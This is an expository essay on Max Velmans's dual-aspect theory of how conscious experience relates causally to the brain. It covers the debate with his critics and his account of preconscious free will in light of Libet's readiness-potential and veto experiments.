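# Max Velmans on How Conscious Experience Could Be Causally Effective

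## Why conscious experience seems to have no effect on the brain

Max Velmans, born in Amsterdam in 1942 and raised in Sydney, is an emeritus professor of psychology at Goldsmiths, University of London. He co-founded the British Psychological Society's section on consciousness and experiential psychology in 1994 and set out his general theory in *Understanding Consciousness* (2000, second edition 2009).

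People assume that what they feel and want changes what they do. For example, someone wishes to lift a finger, and the finger goes up. Yet neuroscience explains the movement by the activity of nerve cells, and that explanation seems to have no place for the wish as the person felt it. Velmans (2002) addressed this puzzle in *How Could Conscious Experiences Affect Brains?*, which opened a debate in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Eight commentaries accompanied the article, and Velmans (2002) replied to them in *Making Sense of Causal Interactions Between Consciousness and Brain*. More commentaries followed in 2003.

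Velmans uses "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like for someone to see, feel, think or want something. The puzzle of how it could affect the brain comes from the principle of causal closure, which holds that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If a muscle contracts because certain nerve cells fired, and they fired because others did, there is nothing left for an experience to cause. Velmans wanted to avoid two responses to this puzzle. Physicalism holds that experiences are nothing more than physical states or functions, so an experience has effects because it is itself one of the physical causes. Epiphenomenalism holds that brain processes cause experiences but experiences cause nothing.

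### Evidence that experience has effects

Velmans starts with clinical reports that imagery can change heart rate, blood pressure and other functions that people do not normally control at will. A more striking example is biofeedback, in which a person sees or hears a signal from their own body and learns to alter it. In one procedure, an experimenter puts a small needle electrode into the base of the thumb, records the activity of a single motor unit (one motor neuron and the muscle fibers it drives), and plays it through a loudspeaker as clicks. According to the psychologists Bernard Baars and Katharine McGovern, people learn to control the unit in about ten minutes, and after half an hour some can play drumrolls on it. They do not learn to control it if the clicks are too faint to hear consciously or their attention is elsewhere.

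In a 1988 study, Hashish, Finman and Harvey used an impressive-looking ultrasound machine to treat patients who had just had wisdom teeth removed. Pain, jaw tightness and swelling all decreased, whether or not the machine was producing ultrasound. The reduced swelling matters because sceptics such as Skrabanek and McCormick held that placebos change only how people feel, not the disease itself.

The psychologist John Kihlstrom adds to the list in *The Seductions of Materialism and the Pleasures of Dualism*, a longer version of his commentary. He cites a 1962 experiment on 13 people sensitive to a plant similar to poison ivy. Eleven reacted less than usual to the real plant when they believed it was harmless, and 12 showed signs of dermatitis from a harmless plant they believed was poisonous. He also cites a study in which a placebo triggered dopamine release in people with Parkinson's disease.

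In 2002, the evidence for all this was mixed. The biofeedback experiment concerns thumb muscles, which people already move at will, so it gives limited support to Baars and McGovern's wider claim that any neuron in the body can come under voluntary control. Kihlstrom acknowledges a 2001 paper by Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche that questioned whether the placebo effect exists. He also reports an older analysis by Evans, who found that a placebo gives a little over half the pain relief of the drug it replaces (54% for aspirin, 56% for morphine). Later researchers disputed that figure, and nobody had shown that it holds for anything except reported pain. Kihlstrom thought the bodily effects were real but wanted more research on them.

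Even if all these results are sound, they leave open whether conscious experience itself had any effect. Doctors explain the results in terms of the brain. They may tell a patient, for example, that imagery relieves pain by filling "gates" in the spinal cord and brain with other messages, so that the pain signal does not get through. This explanation may well be correct, but it leaves out the image as the patient experiences it. Similarly, the dental study shows that something in the patients' state of mind mattered, but it cannot show whether the effect came from the confidence they felt or from the brain activity that went with it.

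### Three problems

The physical world appears causally closed. Velmans argues that an observer could in principle trace a stimulus through the nervous system from input to output without finding a gap that only an experience could fill. Wherever an experience might seem to have an effect, the observer would find that its neural correlate, the brain state that accompanies it, already produces that effect. The same goes for a description of the brain as an information processor. Once someone has specified every step of a procedure, a non-conscious machine could in principle carry it out.

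Velmans allows that higher levels of organisation in the brain can constrain lower ones, much as software controls the switching in a computer. But software acts only through the hardware that embodies it, so this sort of control also leaves no gap in the chain of physical causes that consciousness could fill. The argument requires only that this chain be complete in principle, since nobody has traced a whole voluntary action through a human brain. Causal closure is an assumption supported by the general success of physical explanation.

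The next problem is that people are not conscious of the processing they supposedly control. A patient may know that a calming image slows the heart but not be aware of how it does so. Speech is Velmans's main example. Speakers normally notice only their talk, although the tongue may change shape 12 times a second, each time in coordination with the rest of the vocal apparatus, and Lenneberg estimated in 1967 that a minute of talk involves 10,000 to 15,000 neuromuscular events.

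Velmans uses pauses in speech to argue that planning what to say, like controlling the muscles that say it, is not conscious. Breathing pauses nearly always fall at the boundaries of clauses and sentences, and seem to accompany the largely automatic process of constructing grammar. Hesitation pauses tend to fall inside clauses, while the speaker is forming an idea or searching for a word. If planning were conscious, people should be able to notice themselves doing it during these hesitations. Velmans invites readers to try. They may notice a sense of effort, but not how they form the idea, search memory or judge that one word fits better than another. The same applies to silent thinking in words, because inner speech is also already formed when people become conscious of it.

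The philosopher Robert Van Gulick replied in his commentary that control does not require this kind of knowledge, since people can operate computers without knowing machine code. Velmans agreed, and said the real issue was whether the experience itself enters into the physical processing. This is a considerable concession, because it means that people's ignorance of the details does not show that their experience has no effect. The argument again depends mainly on causal closure.

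Experience also seems to come too late to have an effect. Velmans had already argued this in *Is Human Information Processing Conscious?* (1991). People asked to press a button as soon as they feel a touch on the skin typically take around 100 milliseconds. Benjamin Libet and colleagues found in 1979 that awareness of the touch takes at least 200 milliseconds to develop, and up to 500 if the touch is barely detectable. Gomes re-examined Libet's data in *The Interpretation of Libet's Results on the Timing of Conscious Events* (2002) and arrived at a minimum of about 230 milliseconds, provided the values are statistically significant. On these figures, people press the button before they feel the touch, although it seems to them that they felt it first.

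Part of the evidence for the delay comes from masking. Experimenters found that an electrical stimulus applied directly to the part of the cortex that handles touch could block the sensation up to 200 milliseconds after the signal from the skin had arrived there. Velmans takes this to mean that the touch had not yet entered awareness. But the stimulus might instead have erased the memory of a sensation that had already begun, in which case the delay could be shorter.

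Velmans gives the example of reading the sentence "The forest ranger did not permit us to enter the reserve without a permit." Most readers silently stress the second syllable of the first "permit" and the first syllable of the last one. To get the stress right, the brain must have worked out the grammar and meaning before the word sounded in the reader's head. Decisions to move may also begin before we are conscious of them, since Libet found in 1985 that the brain starts preparing a movement before the person reports a wish to make it.

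### What makes a process "conscious"

Velmans distinguishes three senses in which a process may be called "conscious". In the first sense, a process is conscious if the person is conscious of it, as when someone working on a problem can follow some of the steps in their thoughts. In the second, it is conscious if it results in an experience. When reading, for example, a person is aware of the words and perhaps of understanding them, but not of the operations that recognised them. In the third, it is conscious if the experience causally influences the process.

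People tend to infer that an experience affects a process because they are aware of the process or because the experience results from it. Velmans thinks that neither supports the inference. Being aware of a process does not mean that the awareness controls it, just as watching a kettle does not control when it boils. And if the experience results from a process, it comes after the process has finished. The kettle comparison is not quite fair, because a kettle is separate from the person watching it, whereas a thought and the awareness of that thought belong to the same mind and could conceivably interact. But anyone who thinks they do still needs to explain how.

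In 1991 Velmans concluded that no human information processing is conscious in the causal sense. That sounds like epiphenomenalism, and Mangan (1991), in *Epi-arguments for epiphenomenalism*, took him to be arguing for it. Velmans denied that this was a full account, since his conclusion holds only for what an outside observer can find. But Susan Blackmore, reviewing the 2002 debate in the Times Higher Education Supplement (*Do you believe in zombies?*, 2004), wrote that conscious experiences simply "couldn't and don't" affect brains.

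Van Gulick objected that the argument about timing was directed against a position nobody held, because no everyday or scientific view of the mind supposes that an experience produces the processing that gives rise to it. Velmans answered that many psychologists had in effect supposed this in the way they designed and interpreted their studies. They compared performance on a task with and without awareness of a stimulus, and attributed any difference to consciousness.

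A 1980 experiment by Anthony Marcel, which Velmans discusses in the 1991 article, shows how tempting it is to credit consciousness with effects that attention may produce. Marcel showed people three words in a row, such as "save", "bank" and "river". When people could see "bank" clearly, it sped up their response to the third word only if that word fitted the meaning suggested by the first. After "save", "bank" helped with "money" but not with "river". When a masking pattern hid "bank" from awareness, it helped with both. This does not show that consciousness selects the right meaning, because the mask also disrupts focal attention, the detailed processing that the brain gives to whatever a person is attending to. Attention could select the meaning and also produce the experience. The same objection applies to the biofeedback result. People are not attending to the clicks they do not consciously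 hear, so their failure to learn from those clicks does not show that learning depends on the experience of hearing.

This corrects a common mistake in interpreting experiments, but it does not refute Van Gulick's point, because an experience that comes too late to affect its own causes may still affect what happens next. The psychologist George Mandler made a similar proposal. He suggested that information receives extra activation once it becomes conscious, which makes it more likely to guide later thought and action. Velmans objected that information needs no such boost, since it reaches consciousness only because it is already more active than its competitors, but this does not show that the boost never occurs.

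By 2002 Velmans openly granted that a toothache can last long enough to send someone to the dentist. But he leaves the pain itself out of the physical explanation because of causal closure. The pain's neural correlate can account for every movement on the way to the dentist. Of his three problems, then, closure matters most to his argument.

### Why not dualism or physicalism?

Dualist interactionists hold that consciousness exists in its own right and acts on the brain from outside. Velmans briefly dismisses this view because it does not explain how an experience could act on a causally closed physical world, govern processes the person knows nothing about, or affect events that came before the experience.

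Velmans spends much longer on physicalism, which would remove the puzzle, at least in principle. Physicalists such as Ullin Place and J.J.C. Smart claimed that science would discover that an ache is a certain kind of brain process, though the two terms differ in meaning, just as astronomers discovered that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. Velmans replies that neuroscience can discover only the causes and correlates of an experience, and that neither causation nor correlation amounts to identity.

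The argument depends on how identity, correlation and causation differ. If A is identical to B, then B is identical to A, and they share all their properties (a principle called Leibniz's law). Correlation also runs both ways, but correlated things need not share properties. Height and weight, for example, are correlated but different. Causation runs one way and doesn't require shared properties either. A rock thrown into a pond causes ripples, but the ripples don't cause the throw, and rocks are not much like ripples. So even a perfect one-to-one match between an experience and a brain state would not prove that they are the same. That would require showing that all their properties match, and Velmans thinks that few, if any, appear to.

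Velmans also finds the usual analogies unconvincing. Genes were hypothetical entities until biologists found that they are made of DNA, whereas people know that a bee sting hurts without any help from neuroscience. When physicists say that lightning is nothing more than moving electric charge, they mean the event in the sky, not the flash as someone sees it. John Searle argues that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain as liquidity is of water, but Velmans replies that the feature of the brain that best matches liquidity is "sponginess".

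The first half of this argument, that correlation does not establish identity, is hard to fault. The second half, that experiences and brain states really do have different properties, is weaker because it relies on how they appear, and appearances can mislead about identity. A twinge in the knee might be a state of the nervous system even if the person feeling it does not know this. The philosopher Steve Torrance cautiously raised this defence in his commentary, but Velmans was not persuaded by it either. He thought that someone could know everything about the neural correlates of an experience and still have reason to doubt that the experience was identical to them.

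Torrance's main, more modest suggestion was that, without a better theory, it seems reasonable to suppose that experiences and brain states are identical, because that would explain why they go together. Scientists often accept a hypothesis because it explains the data better than its rivals, so the lack of direct proof of identity does not refute physicalism. Velmans replied that a better theory was available.

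## Velmans's dual-aspect account of mental causation and the objections to it

Velmans had in mind dual-aspect monism, the view that experience and brain activity are two aspects of one underlying thing and that neither reduces to the other. The view goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. In Velmans's version, each person has one mental life, which can be known in two ways. That person knows it from the first-person perspective, by having the experiences, and others know it from the third-person perspective, by observing the person's behaviour and brain.

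Velmans does not think either perspective is automatically more accurate. A scientist with a brain scanner can learn the physical form of someone's mental state, which the person does not know. But only the person knows what the state is like, because the scientist cannot observe that by inspecting the brain. Since a full description needs both, he calls the mind "psychophysical" rather than physical or mental. If he is right, someone who explains an action by what they felt and a neuroscientist who explains it by the firing of nerve cells may both be correct.

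### How an experience matches its neural correlate

If a conscious experience and its neural correlate are two views of one thing, they should match in some way. Velmans makes three assumptions about the neural correlate, which he distinguishes from the earlier brain processes that produce the experience.

Velmans assumes that the neural correlate of an experience is a representation, because experiences are always experiences of something. Searle disagrees, citing sudden anxiety about nothing in particular. Velmans answers that even this anxiety represents a state of the person's own body and brain that signals danger, much as a pain represents damage to part of the body. He also assumes that the correlate represents the same thing as the experience, since otherwise it would not be the correlate of that experience. Finally, he assumes that the two have the same "grain", or fineness of detail.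 If someone can just tell two shades of green apart, there must be a corresponding difference in their brain. Researchers in psychophysics, who measure how experience varies with physical stimuli, already take this for granted.

Velmans concludes that an experience and its correlate in the brain encode identical information in different formats. In their commentary, *How Velmans' conscious experiences affected our brains*, the computer scientists Ron Chrisley and Aaron Sloman thought this too strong. They suggested that the physical side must contain at least as much information as the experience, and will typically contain more. Velmans replied that any extra information in the brain is not part of the correlate. This makes it true by definition that the correlate contains no more information than the experience, but it could still turn out to contain less, if people could notice a difference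 between two experiences when nothing in their brains differed.

The psychologist Sam Rakover doubted that laws linking experiences to brain states would be scientific. He argued that both sides of the equation for a falling body have the same units, and that no equation for pain could meet this requirement. Velmans accepted this but pointed out that psychologists already use a law with the same defect. Stevens' power law, J = kIˣ, relates the judged intensity of a stimulus (J) to its physical intensity (I), where k is a scaling constant and x depends on the sense involved. For loudness, x is about 0.3, so a sound has to become ten times as intense to seem twice as loud.

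Velmans compares a videotape of *Hamlet* with the same play on a television screen to show that identical information does not require identical things. The tape holds the play as patterns of magnetism and the screen displays it as patterns of light, and nobody would say that the picture is just the tape. But a tape and a screen are two separate objects, and anyone can look at both. Chrisley and Sloman objected that the comparison therefore supports the existence of two things rather than one, the opposite of what Velmans wants. He replied that he meant it only to illustrate how the same information can take two forms.

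His other main analogy, electromagnetism, does involve a single underlying thing. Moving a wire through a magnetic field produces a current, and passing a current through a wire produces a magnetic field. Physicists treat both the current and the field as manifestations of electromagnetism. They do not say that the current is just the field, or that the two are unrelated kinds of energy that happen to interact. Maxwell's equations describe precisely how the two are related, and Velmans hopes that neuroscientists will find similar laws for experiences and their correlates.

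Libet objected that an outside observer can detect both halves of such analogies but cannot detect an experience. Velmans had already conceded that no purely physical system is an exact parallel. The analogy with electromagnetism is also inexact about causation. Physicists need both electric and magnetic fields in their equations to predict how a moving charge will behave, but on Velmans's account, a neuroscientist could in principle predict everything the body does without mentioning experience.

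### Four ways to explain a slower heartbeat

Velmans's main example is someone who relaxes by imagining that they are lying in a green field on a summer's day. Their breathing slows, their muscles loosen and their heart rate drops. There are four kinds of causal account that someone might give of this episode:

| Kind of account | Example | Where the perspective switches |
|---|---|---|
| Physical to physical | Activity in the visual areas of the brain affects the nerves that control the heart, and the heart slows. | Nowhere: third-person throughout |
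| Physical to mental | A therapist's voice stimulates the person's ears and auditory system, and they see the field in their mind. | From third-person to first-person, between the brain activity and the image |
| Mental to mental | The image of the field makes the person feel calm. | Nowhere: first-person throughout |
| Mental to physical | The image of the field slows the person's heart. | From first-person to third-person, between the image and the measured heart rate |

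Velmans calls the change of viewpoint in the two mixed accounts "perspectival switching". He thinks mental causation seems mysterious partly because people do not notice that they are switching. "The image slowed my heart" sounds as if something non-physical had acted on a muscle. On his reading, the speaker identifies the cause by what it was like to experience it and the effect by what an instrument would measure. An observer who knew the neural correlate of the image could redescribe the cause in neural terms, which would make the whole account third-person.

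Accounts that combine physical processes with conscious experience are common. Textbooks explain vision by following light into the eye and signals through the brain, and then describe what the person sees. Such accounts can also be more useful than purely physical ones. A patient can hold on to, deepen or change a mental image, but would not know how to follow an instruction to alter the activity of their visual cortex.

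Velmans compares the relation between the image a patient experiences and whatever slows the heart to a game of billiards. A player sees the white ball hit the red one and the red one roll away. This experience represents a real collision well enough to play by, and a quantum-mechanical description of the balls would not help the player. But the experience does not move the balls. In the same way, he says, when people experience a thought leading to an action, or an image leading to calm, the experience represents a causal sequence in their body and brain but is not itself that sequence. For example, someone who touches a hot iron feels as if the pain made them pull their hand away, although the reflex happens before the pain forms.

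This comparison fits awkwardly with the rest of the theory. If the image is an aspect of the process that slows the heart, it is much closer to the cause than a spectator's view of a ball is to the ball. If it only represents that process, as the player's experience represents the collision, it seems to have no more influence on the heart than the player's experience has on the red ball. Velmans makes both claims, and several of his critics' objections depend on which one he can defend.

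### Is there anything left for experience to cause?

Van Gulick argued that if physical factors completely explain physical events, there is no room for factors seen from another perspective to cause those events as well. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had used this point to argue that anyone who accepts causal closure must hold either that mental states reduce to physical ones or that they have no effects.

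Velmans agreed with Van Gulick about purely physical events but replied that the mind, his subject, is not purely physical, so a neural description gives only a partial view of what it is and how it works. He added that he had never claimed that experiences intervene in the brain's physical workings, so he did not need to reduce them to something physical to explain how they could.

This reply does not address the cases that made the problem interesting. A slowing heart and the reduced swelling in the dental patients are purely physical events. If physical causes fully account for them, the experience does not help explain why they happened. The neural description leaves out what it was like for the patient to relax, but that is not a missing cause. A second description of the same events therefore does not resolve Kim's dilemma, which is about causes.

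Velmans does better against a related objection from Chrisley and Sloman, the problem of overdetermination. If a brain state is enough to produce an effect and the experience produces it too, the effect has two sufficient causes, like the death of a man whom two assassins shoot at the same moment. It would be strange if this happened every time someone acted on a feeling. Velmans answered that explanations in terms of experiences and brain states do not compete, because each describes only part of what the mind is. If the experience and the brain state are one event that two people know in different ways, there is only one cause, which is as much an experience as a brain state.

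But then it matters which aspect of the event causes the effect. A red brick breaks a window because of its weight and speed, not its redness, even though all of these are properties of one brick. Chrisley and Sloman wrote that we would like our conscious states to have effects because they are the mental states they are, not because they are identical to some physical state. Velmans heartily agreed and counted this as another reason to reject physicalism, but his own theory has the same difficulty. If the physical aspect of the event is enough to slow the heart, the image as the patient experiences it could be as irrelevant to the effect as the brick's redness.

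In *Volition and Property Dualism*, Mangan (2003) discussed how to use the words "mental" and "physical", and argued that in Velmans's theory the brain constantly shapes what people are conscious of, but consciousness never affects the brain. Velmans denied this in *Preconscious Free Will*. He said that accounts running from brain to experience and from experience to brain both involve perspectival switching, so neither is more legitimate than the other.

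This reply partly answers Mangan's objection. Earlier brain activity produces a state with both a neural and an experiential aspect, and that state then affects the body. If it is correct to say that the brain caused the image, it should be equally correct to say that the image slowed the heart. But Velmans says in the same reply that the evidence "weighs decisively" against a third-person causal role for experience in the brain. The asymmetry Mangan identified therefore remains in the explanations, because nobody can explain why the image appeared without mentioning something other than an experience, but an observer could explain why the heart slowed without mentioning the image.

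### Is it physicalism under another name?

If brain processes can account for everything the body does, how does Velmans differ from a physicalist? Torrance put this as a question about unity. If the neuroscientist's facts and the subject's facts belong to one thing, and the neuroscientist's side of it is physical, must the subject's side be physical too?

Van Gulick made a similar suggestion using an analogy with economics. Nobody worries about a "money/matter problem", even though economists describe markets in terms that physicists do not use. Mental states might likewise be physical in the end but easier to describe at a higher level, a view philosophers call nonreductive physicalism.

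Velmans told Torrance that the underlying mind is neither physical nor mental, since it has to support both of the views people have of it. Against Van Gulick, he argued that higher levels of description do not help. Experiences have many levels, as do accounts of brain and behaviour. The experience of being the Prince of Wales, for example, depends on culture and history, while the experience of a sound depends largely on one person's brain. But an account of how someone's brain or behaviour works, at any level, still does not describe what they experience. This is a reasonable way to distinguish pain from money, since economists can study everything about money from the outside.

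Mangan defended physicalism more directly, arguing that whatever a physical process causes is presumably physical too, and that physicists accept plenty of things nobody can observe, such as subatomic particles. Velmans replied that people can observe their own experiences, and that presuming those experiences are physical assumes what physicalists need to prove.

Velmans had accused Searle of merely relabelling consciousness by calling it physical, and one could say the same of the word "psychophysical", which joins "psycho" to "physical" without explaining how one thing can be both. Libet objected that there was no way of knowing what the underlying substrate is and that it was difficult to explain how it could have both qualities. Velmans agreed that this was difficult to explain but held that having both qualities was a readily observable fact about the mind, which people know through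 its two aspects. That is not quite right, because people observe an experience from one side and a brain from the other. They have to infer that these belong to a single thing, and physicalists draw a different inference from the same observations.

The psychologist K. Ramakrishna Rao, by contrast, thought that Velmans should have given consciousness priority over matter. He drew on the Indian tradition of Samkhya-Yoga, in which consciousness is fundamental and the mind is physical. He also accused Velmans of trying to settle what exists by discussing how people know it. Velmans answered that both consciousness and the brain really exist as aspects of the mind, and that taking either one as basic leaves the other unexplained. Velmans and the physicalists therefore disagree about what exists, but not about what makes the body move.

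### Could evidence count against the theory?

The psychologist Jeffrey Gray thought that Velmans had offered an analysis of what people mean when they speak from different perspectives, and that no experiment could test it. Gray wanted to know how the brain creates experiences and how it inspects them. Velmans thought that researchers could answer the first question by finding the brain conditions necessary and sufficient for an experience. He took the second to be another case of perspectival switching, because talk of the brain inspecting its experience combines a neuroscientific explanation of how one brain system reads information from another with a person's description of what it is like to attend to their own experience.

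Velmans also insisted that he was making a claim about the mind, and he listed findings that would challenge it:

- the mind has no unconscious processing
- the felt qualities of experience do not exist
- neural correlates are not representations that encode the same information as experiences
- consciousness is a field that acts on the brain, as Libet proposed

Velmans said he would abandon the idea of complementary perspectives if people's everyday insights into their own minds turned out to be largely wrong.

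These are real risks, but most of them concern assumptions that Velmans shares with his opponents. Many physicalists also expect experiences to match brain states closely and expect people to understand themselves fairly well. An epiphenomenalist could expect the same, on the grounds that the brain produces both the behaviour and a reliable experience of it. Evidence for Libet's field would be a problem for all three views, because it would mean that causal closure is false. None of the findings on the list would favour dual-aspect monism over both rivals, so Gray's objection largely stands. Velmans replied that physicalism is no easier to falsify, and he had a point, because a physicalist can accept any correlation between experience and brain activity and say that the two are identical.

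### Does experience have real causal power?

Rao had raised the main issue with Velmans years earlier, in the debate over the 1991 article. If consciousness has effects from the first-person perspective but not from the third-person perspective, does it really have them or only appear to? Velmans (1993) gave two possible answers in *Consciousness, Causality and Complementarity*.

One argument follows the physicist Niels Bohr. Electrons behave like waves in some experiments and like particles in others, and Bohr held that it makes no sense to ask which they really are. Under conditions where they behave like waves, they are waves. Similarly, if experience has effects when people observe their minds from the inside, then under those conditions it has effects, and there is no further question to ask. Velmans says the parallel is limited, because scientists observe both waves and particles from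 the outside. Another difference is that physicists see wave and particle behaviour in different experiments, whereas the first-person and third-person accounts of a slowing heart describe the same heartbeat on the same occasion, so it still makes sense to ask what slowed the heart.

The other answer is that observations are always observations of something. On this view, the experience and the observed brain activity both represent a single causal process in what Kant called the "thing itself". Velmans leans towards this answer. Its advantage is that it treats the two perspectives alike, since the neurons a scientist sees are also only an appearance of the underlying process. But it attributes causal power to that process and not to the experience as such. The third-person appearance is also potentially more complete, since only it could include every step from stimulus to movement.

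In 1993 Velmans wrote that epiphenomenalism appears true from the third-person perspective and false from the first, which helps explain why readers have disagreed so much about his position. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Evidence against epiphenomenalism*, read Velmans's 1991 article as a defence of epiphenomenalism and argued that its own data counted against that view. In her Times Higher Education Supplement review, Blackmore called Van Gulick's argument from closure "devastating" to Velmans's theory. Velmans can reply that her denial that experiences affect brains describes only the third-person view, but he accepts that view as complete where brains are concerned.

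His later comments are consistent with this. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that a conscious intention, once it has arisen, influences the mental processing that follows. Velmans (2004) called this causal story accurate but said that it "remains a first-person story", compatible with a third-person account of the same processing. He had told Chrisley and Sloman that experiences have causal powers in the sense that any phenomena can have them. In his view, experiences only represent the workings of the mind, but from the first-person perspective people can take them to be those workings.

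This is enough to justify saying that an image slowed someone's heart, because the speaker picks out a real cause by the aspect of it that the person knows best. It does not follow that the heart slowed because of what the image was like. To show that, Velmans would have to show that the heart would have behaved differently if the same physical process had occurred without the experience, and causal closure rules out any such difference. He could object that the process could never occur without the experience, since he holds that an experience is inseparable from its correlate. But two things can be inseparable without both contributing to an effect. For example, a coin must have both a front and a back, but the picture on the front does not affect how fast the coin falls.

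## Preconscious free will and conscious agency

Velmans also applied his theory to free will. He accepted Libet's finding that the brain starts preparing a movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it, but argued that the act could still be free.

### Libet's experiment

In 1965 Kornhuber and Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow change in electrical potential at the scalp that begins up to a second or more before a voluntary movement. Their discovery did not show when people become aware of wanting to move, so Libet set out to measure this. His participants watched a spot of light travel round the edge of a screen like the second hand of a clock, but with each revolution taking 2.56 seconds. They flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, without planning the moment, and then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. A readiness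 potential is not visible in a single recording, so researchers line up about 40 recordings at the moment of movement and average them, as the neuroscientist Susan Pockett (2007) explains in *The Concept of Free Will*.

The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported the wish to move about 200 milliseconds before it, so the brain had apparently been preparing for some 350 milliseconds before the wish. Libet also tested how accurately people could use the clock to time a touch on the skin, and found an error of about 50 milliseconds. Allowing for that error, the wish came 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement.

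### Velmans's argument

Velmans accepts that the brain has already chosen by the time the wish to act appears, and that this choice produces both the wish and the movement. He notes that psychologists usually call an act voluntary when it is flexible, can be novel, and involves focused attention. A voluntary process selects among the available options based on the person's needs and goals and the likely consequences. Brain processes can do all this before the person is aware of the result, so Velmans concludes that a preconscious choice can be voluntary.

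Velmans also thinks the choice belongs to the person who makes it, because people consist of their preconscious and unconscious minds as well as what they are aware of. The feeling of choosing freely represents the preconscious process of choosing but does not carry it out. He thinks the feeling is usually accurate, since people feel quite different when someone else controls what they do, or when Parkinson's disease makes a muscle twitch. He calls this view preconscious free will.

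Velmans assumes that the processes behind a choice follow deterministic laws, which makes him a compatibilist, someone who thinks an act can be both free and determined. Libet replied that this was not genuine free will, and Pockett thinks compatibilist definitions of freedom avoid the issue. But in *Volition and the readiness potential* (1999), Gomes independently defended a similar view. He argued that if the free agent is a brain system that weighs aims and values, then the readiness potential is that agent's activity, so it is unsurprising that it precedes awareness of the decision.

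The philosopher Tim Bayne (2024) rejects the idea of a preconscious will in *Against Unconscious Volition*. He argues that volition cannot be unconscious because it is something a whole person does, rather than something a system inside them does. Velmans agrees that the whole person chooses, but he counts everything in their mind as part of them. Being part of a person is not enough to make a process a choice. The processes that keep someone balanced while they reach for a shelf are also part of them and respond flexibly to what they are trying to do, yet nobody would call each adjustment a decision. Velmans can answer that a voluntary process receives focused attention and results in a conscious wish or decision. Experience would then help to identify which processes are voluntary, even though it does not carry them out.

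### Can consciousness cancel an action?

Libet wanted to keep a more active role for consciousness. He argued that the 150 to 200 milliseconds between the wish to move and the movement leave time for a conscious "veto", as when someone feels an urge to do something and stops themselves. He held that the veto could take account of whatever the person was aware of, but that unconscious processes did not have to determine it.

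Velmans asked why a wish should need preconscious preparation if a decision to resist it does not. Such a decision may require someone to remember or imagine the consequences of acting, so it should take at least as long to form as a simple wish. Yet on Libet's account it would take at most 150 milliseconds, compared with 350 for the wish. Velmans also pointed out that people sometimes override a wish not to act, for example when they do something unpleasant out of politeness. In that case a conscious veto would have to start a movement, which Libet thought his experiment had ruled out.

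Velmans supported his argument with studies of how people inhibit unwanted movements. In 1988 Chisholm and Karrer taped the fingers of adults and children to metal levers, pointed to one finger at a time, and asked them to lift it without moving the others. The readiness potential is normally negative, but it was more positive when people kept the other fingers still than when those fingers moved too. Children, who find this harder, showed more positivity than adults. The researchers concluded that the positive shift reflects the effort of inhibiting unwanted movements.

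Konttinen and Lyytinen found something similar in rifle shooters. In a 1993 experiment, they separated aiming from holding the rifle steady. In one condition, the shooters steadied a free rifle in front of a blank white background, and in another they identified a target while the rifle was fixed in place. Aiming made the potential before the trigger pull more negative, and steadying made it more positive. When the shooters did both, the positive shift dominated. In a later study, members of the Finnish national team showed less of this positivity at the front of the head than weaker shooters, presumably because they needed less effort to keep still.

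Libet replied that Karrer's group had only speculated about inhibition, and that the shooters were probably responding to feedback from their muscles. He also asked how anyone could move if inhibition took up the whole second before the act. Velmans answered that the scalp recording combines the activation of some muscles with the inhibition of others, and that responding to feedback still requires control. He conceded that neither set of studies had tested Libet's kind of veto, but added that Libet had not tested it either.

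This concession matters because the participants were suppressing other movements that would spoil an action they meant to perform, not cancelling the action itself. They also knew from the start that they had to keep still, so the recordings cannot show whether the brain began preparing to hold back before the person decided to. But the recordings do show that holding still takes measurable preparation, which makes it less plausible that a veto would need no preparation.

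Velmans later helped to study inhibition. His Goldsmiths publication list includes *Unconscious priming of a no-go response* (2009), with Gethin Hughes and J. W. De Fockert. In a no-go response, a person withholds a movement when they see a particular signal. Priming is the influence of an earlier stimulus on a later response. If a stimulus people do not consciously see can make them more likely to hold back, inhibition does not always begin in consciousness, although withholding a response to a signal is different from resisting an urge of one's own.

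A veto is hard to study because, as Pockett notes, researchers cannot align recordings to a movement that never happens. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes how Schultze-Kraft and colleagues got around this problem in 2016. Participants earned points if they pressed a button with their foot after a green light came on and before a red light told them to stop. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers then trained a computer to recognise each person's readiness potential and turn on the red light when it detected one.

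*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports that people could still stop after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement. *Probing for Intentions* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett, using a different method, had found that people could stop until about 130 milliseconds before moving.

Libet was right that the readiness potential does not commit a person to acting. But the experiment does not support his claim that a veto can occur without unconscious preparation, since the participants stopped because they saw a red light, and their brains had to process the light before they could see it. Other researchers now use the word "veto" without Libet's explanation. *Predict or classify*, for example, presents a model of voluntary action in which particular brain networks carry out the veto.

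### What the readiness potential measures

Libet and Velmans both took the readiness potential as a sign that the brain had begun to carry out a decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) challenged this in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. An accumulator adds up its inputs until the total reaches a threshold. Researchers often use one to model how the brain decides what it is seeing, with sensory evidence as the input. In Libet's task there is no evidence to add up, because participants have no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Schurger and colleagues proposed that the intention to move at some point gives activity in the motor system a weak, constant push towards the threshold, and that random fluctuations determine when it gets there. In each small step of time, the activity changes by:

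(push − leak × current activity) × length of step + random noise

The leak drains activity in proportion to how much there is, so the total tends to fluctuate below the threshold. When it happens to cross the threshold, the person moves.

This could explain the readiness potential without an early decision. The fluctuations are gradual, so activity that has just reached the threshold was usually rising beforehand. Researchers average only the recordings that end in a movement, aligned to the moment of movement, so the average shows these rises but leaves out similar ones that did not lead to movement. Schurger and colleagues chose their model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced the early part of the readiness potential (r² = 0.96).

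They also ran a new version of Libet's experiment with 16 people, interrupting them at random times with a click that signalled them to press the button at once. If the motor system is always fluctuating, people should respond fastest when the click comes while it is close to the threshold. As expected, the voltage in the half-second before the unpredictable click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third.

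The dualist neuroscientist John Eccles had suggested in 1985 that the early readiness potential was spontaneous activity, which an immaterial mind then exploited. Gomes pointed out in 1999 that the activity could be spontaneous without an immaterial mind exploiting it, but he saw no way to test this. Without a movement, researchers had no common moment at which to line up their recordings until the clicks provided one.

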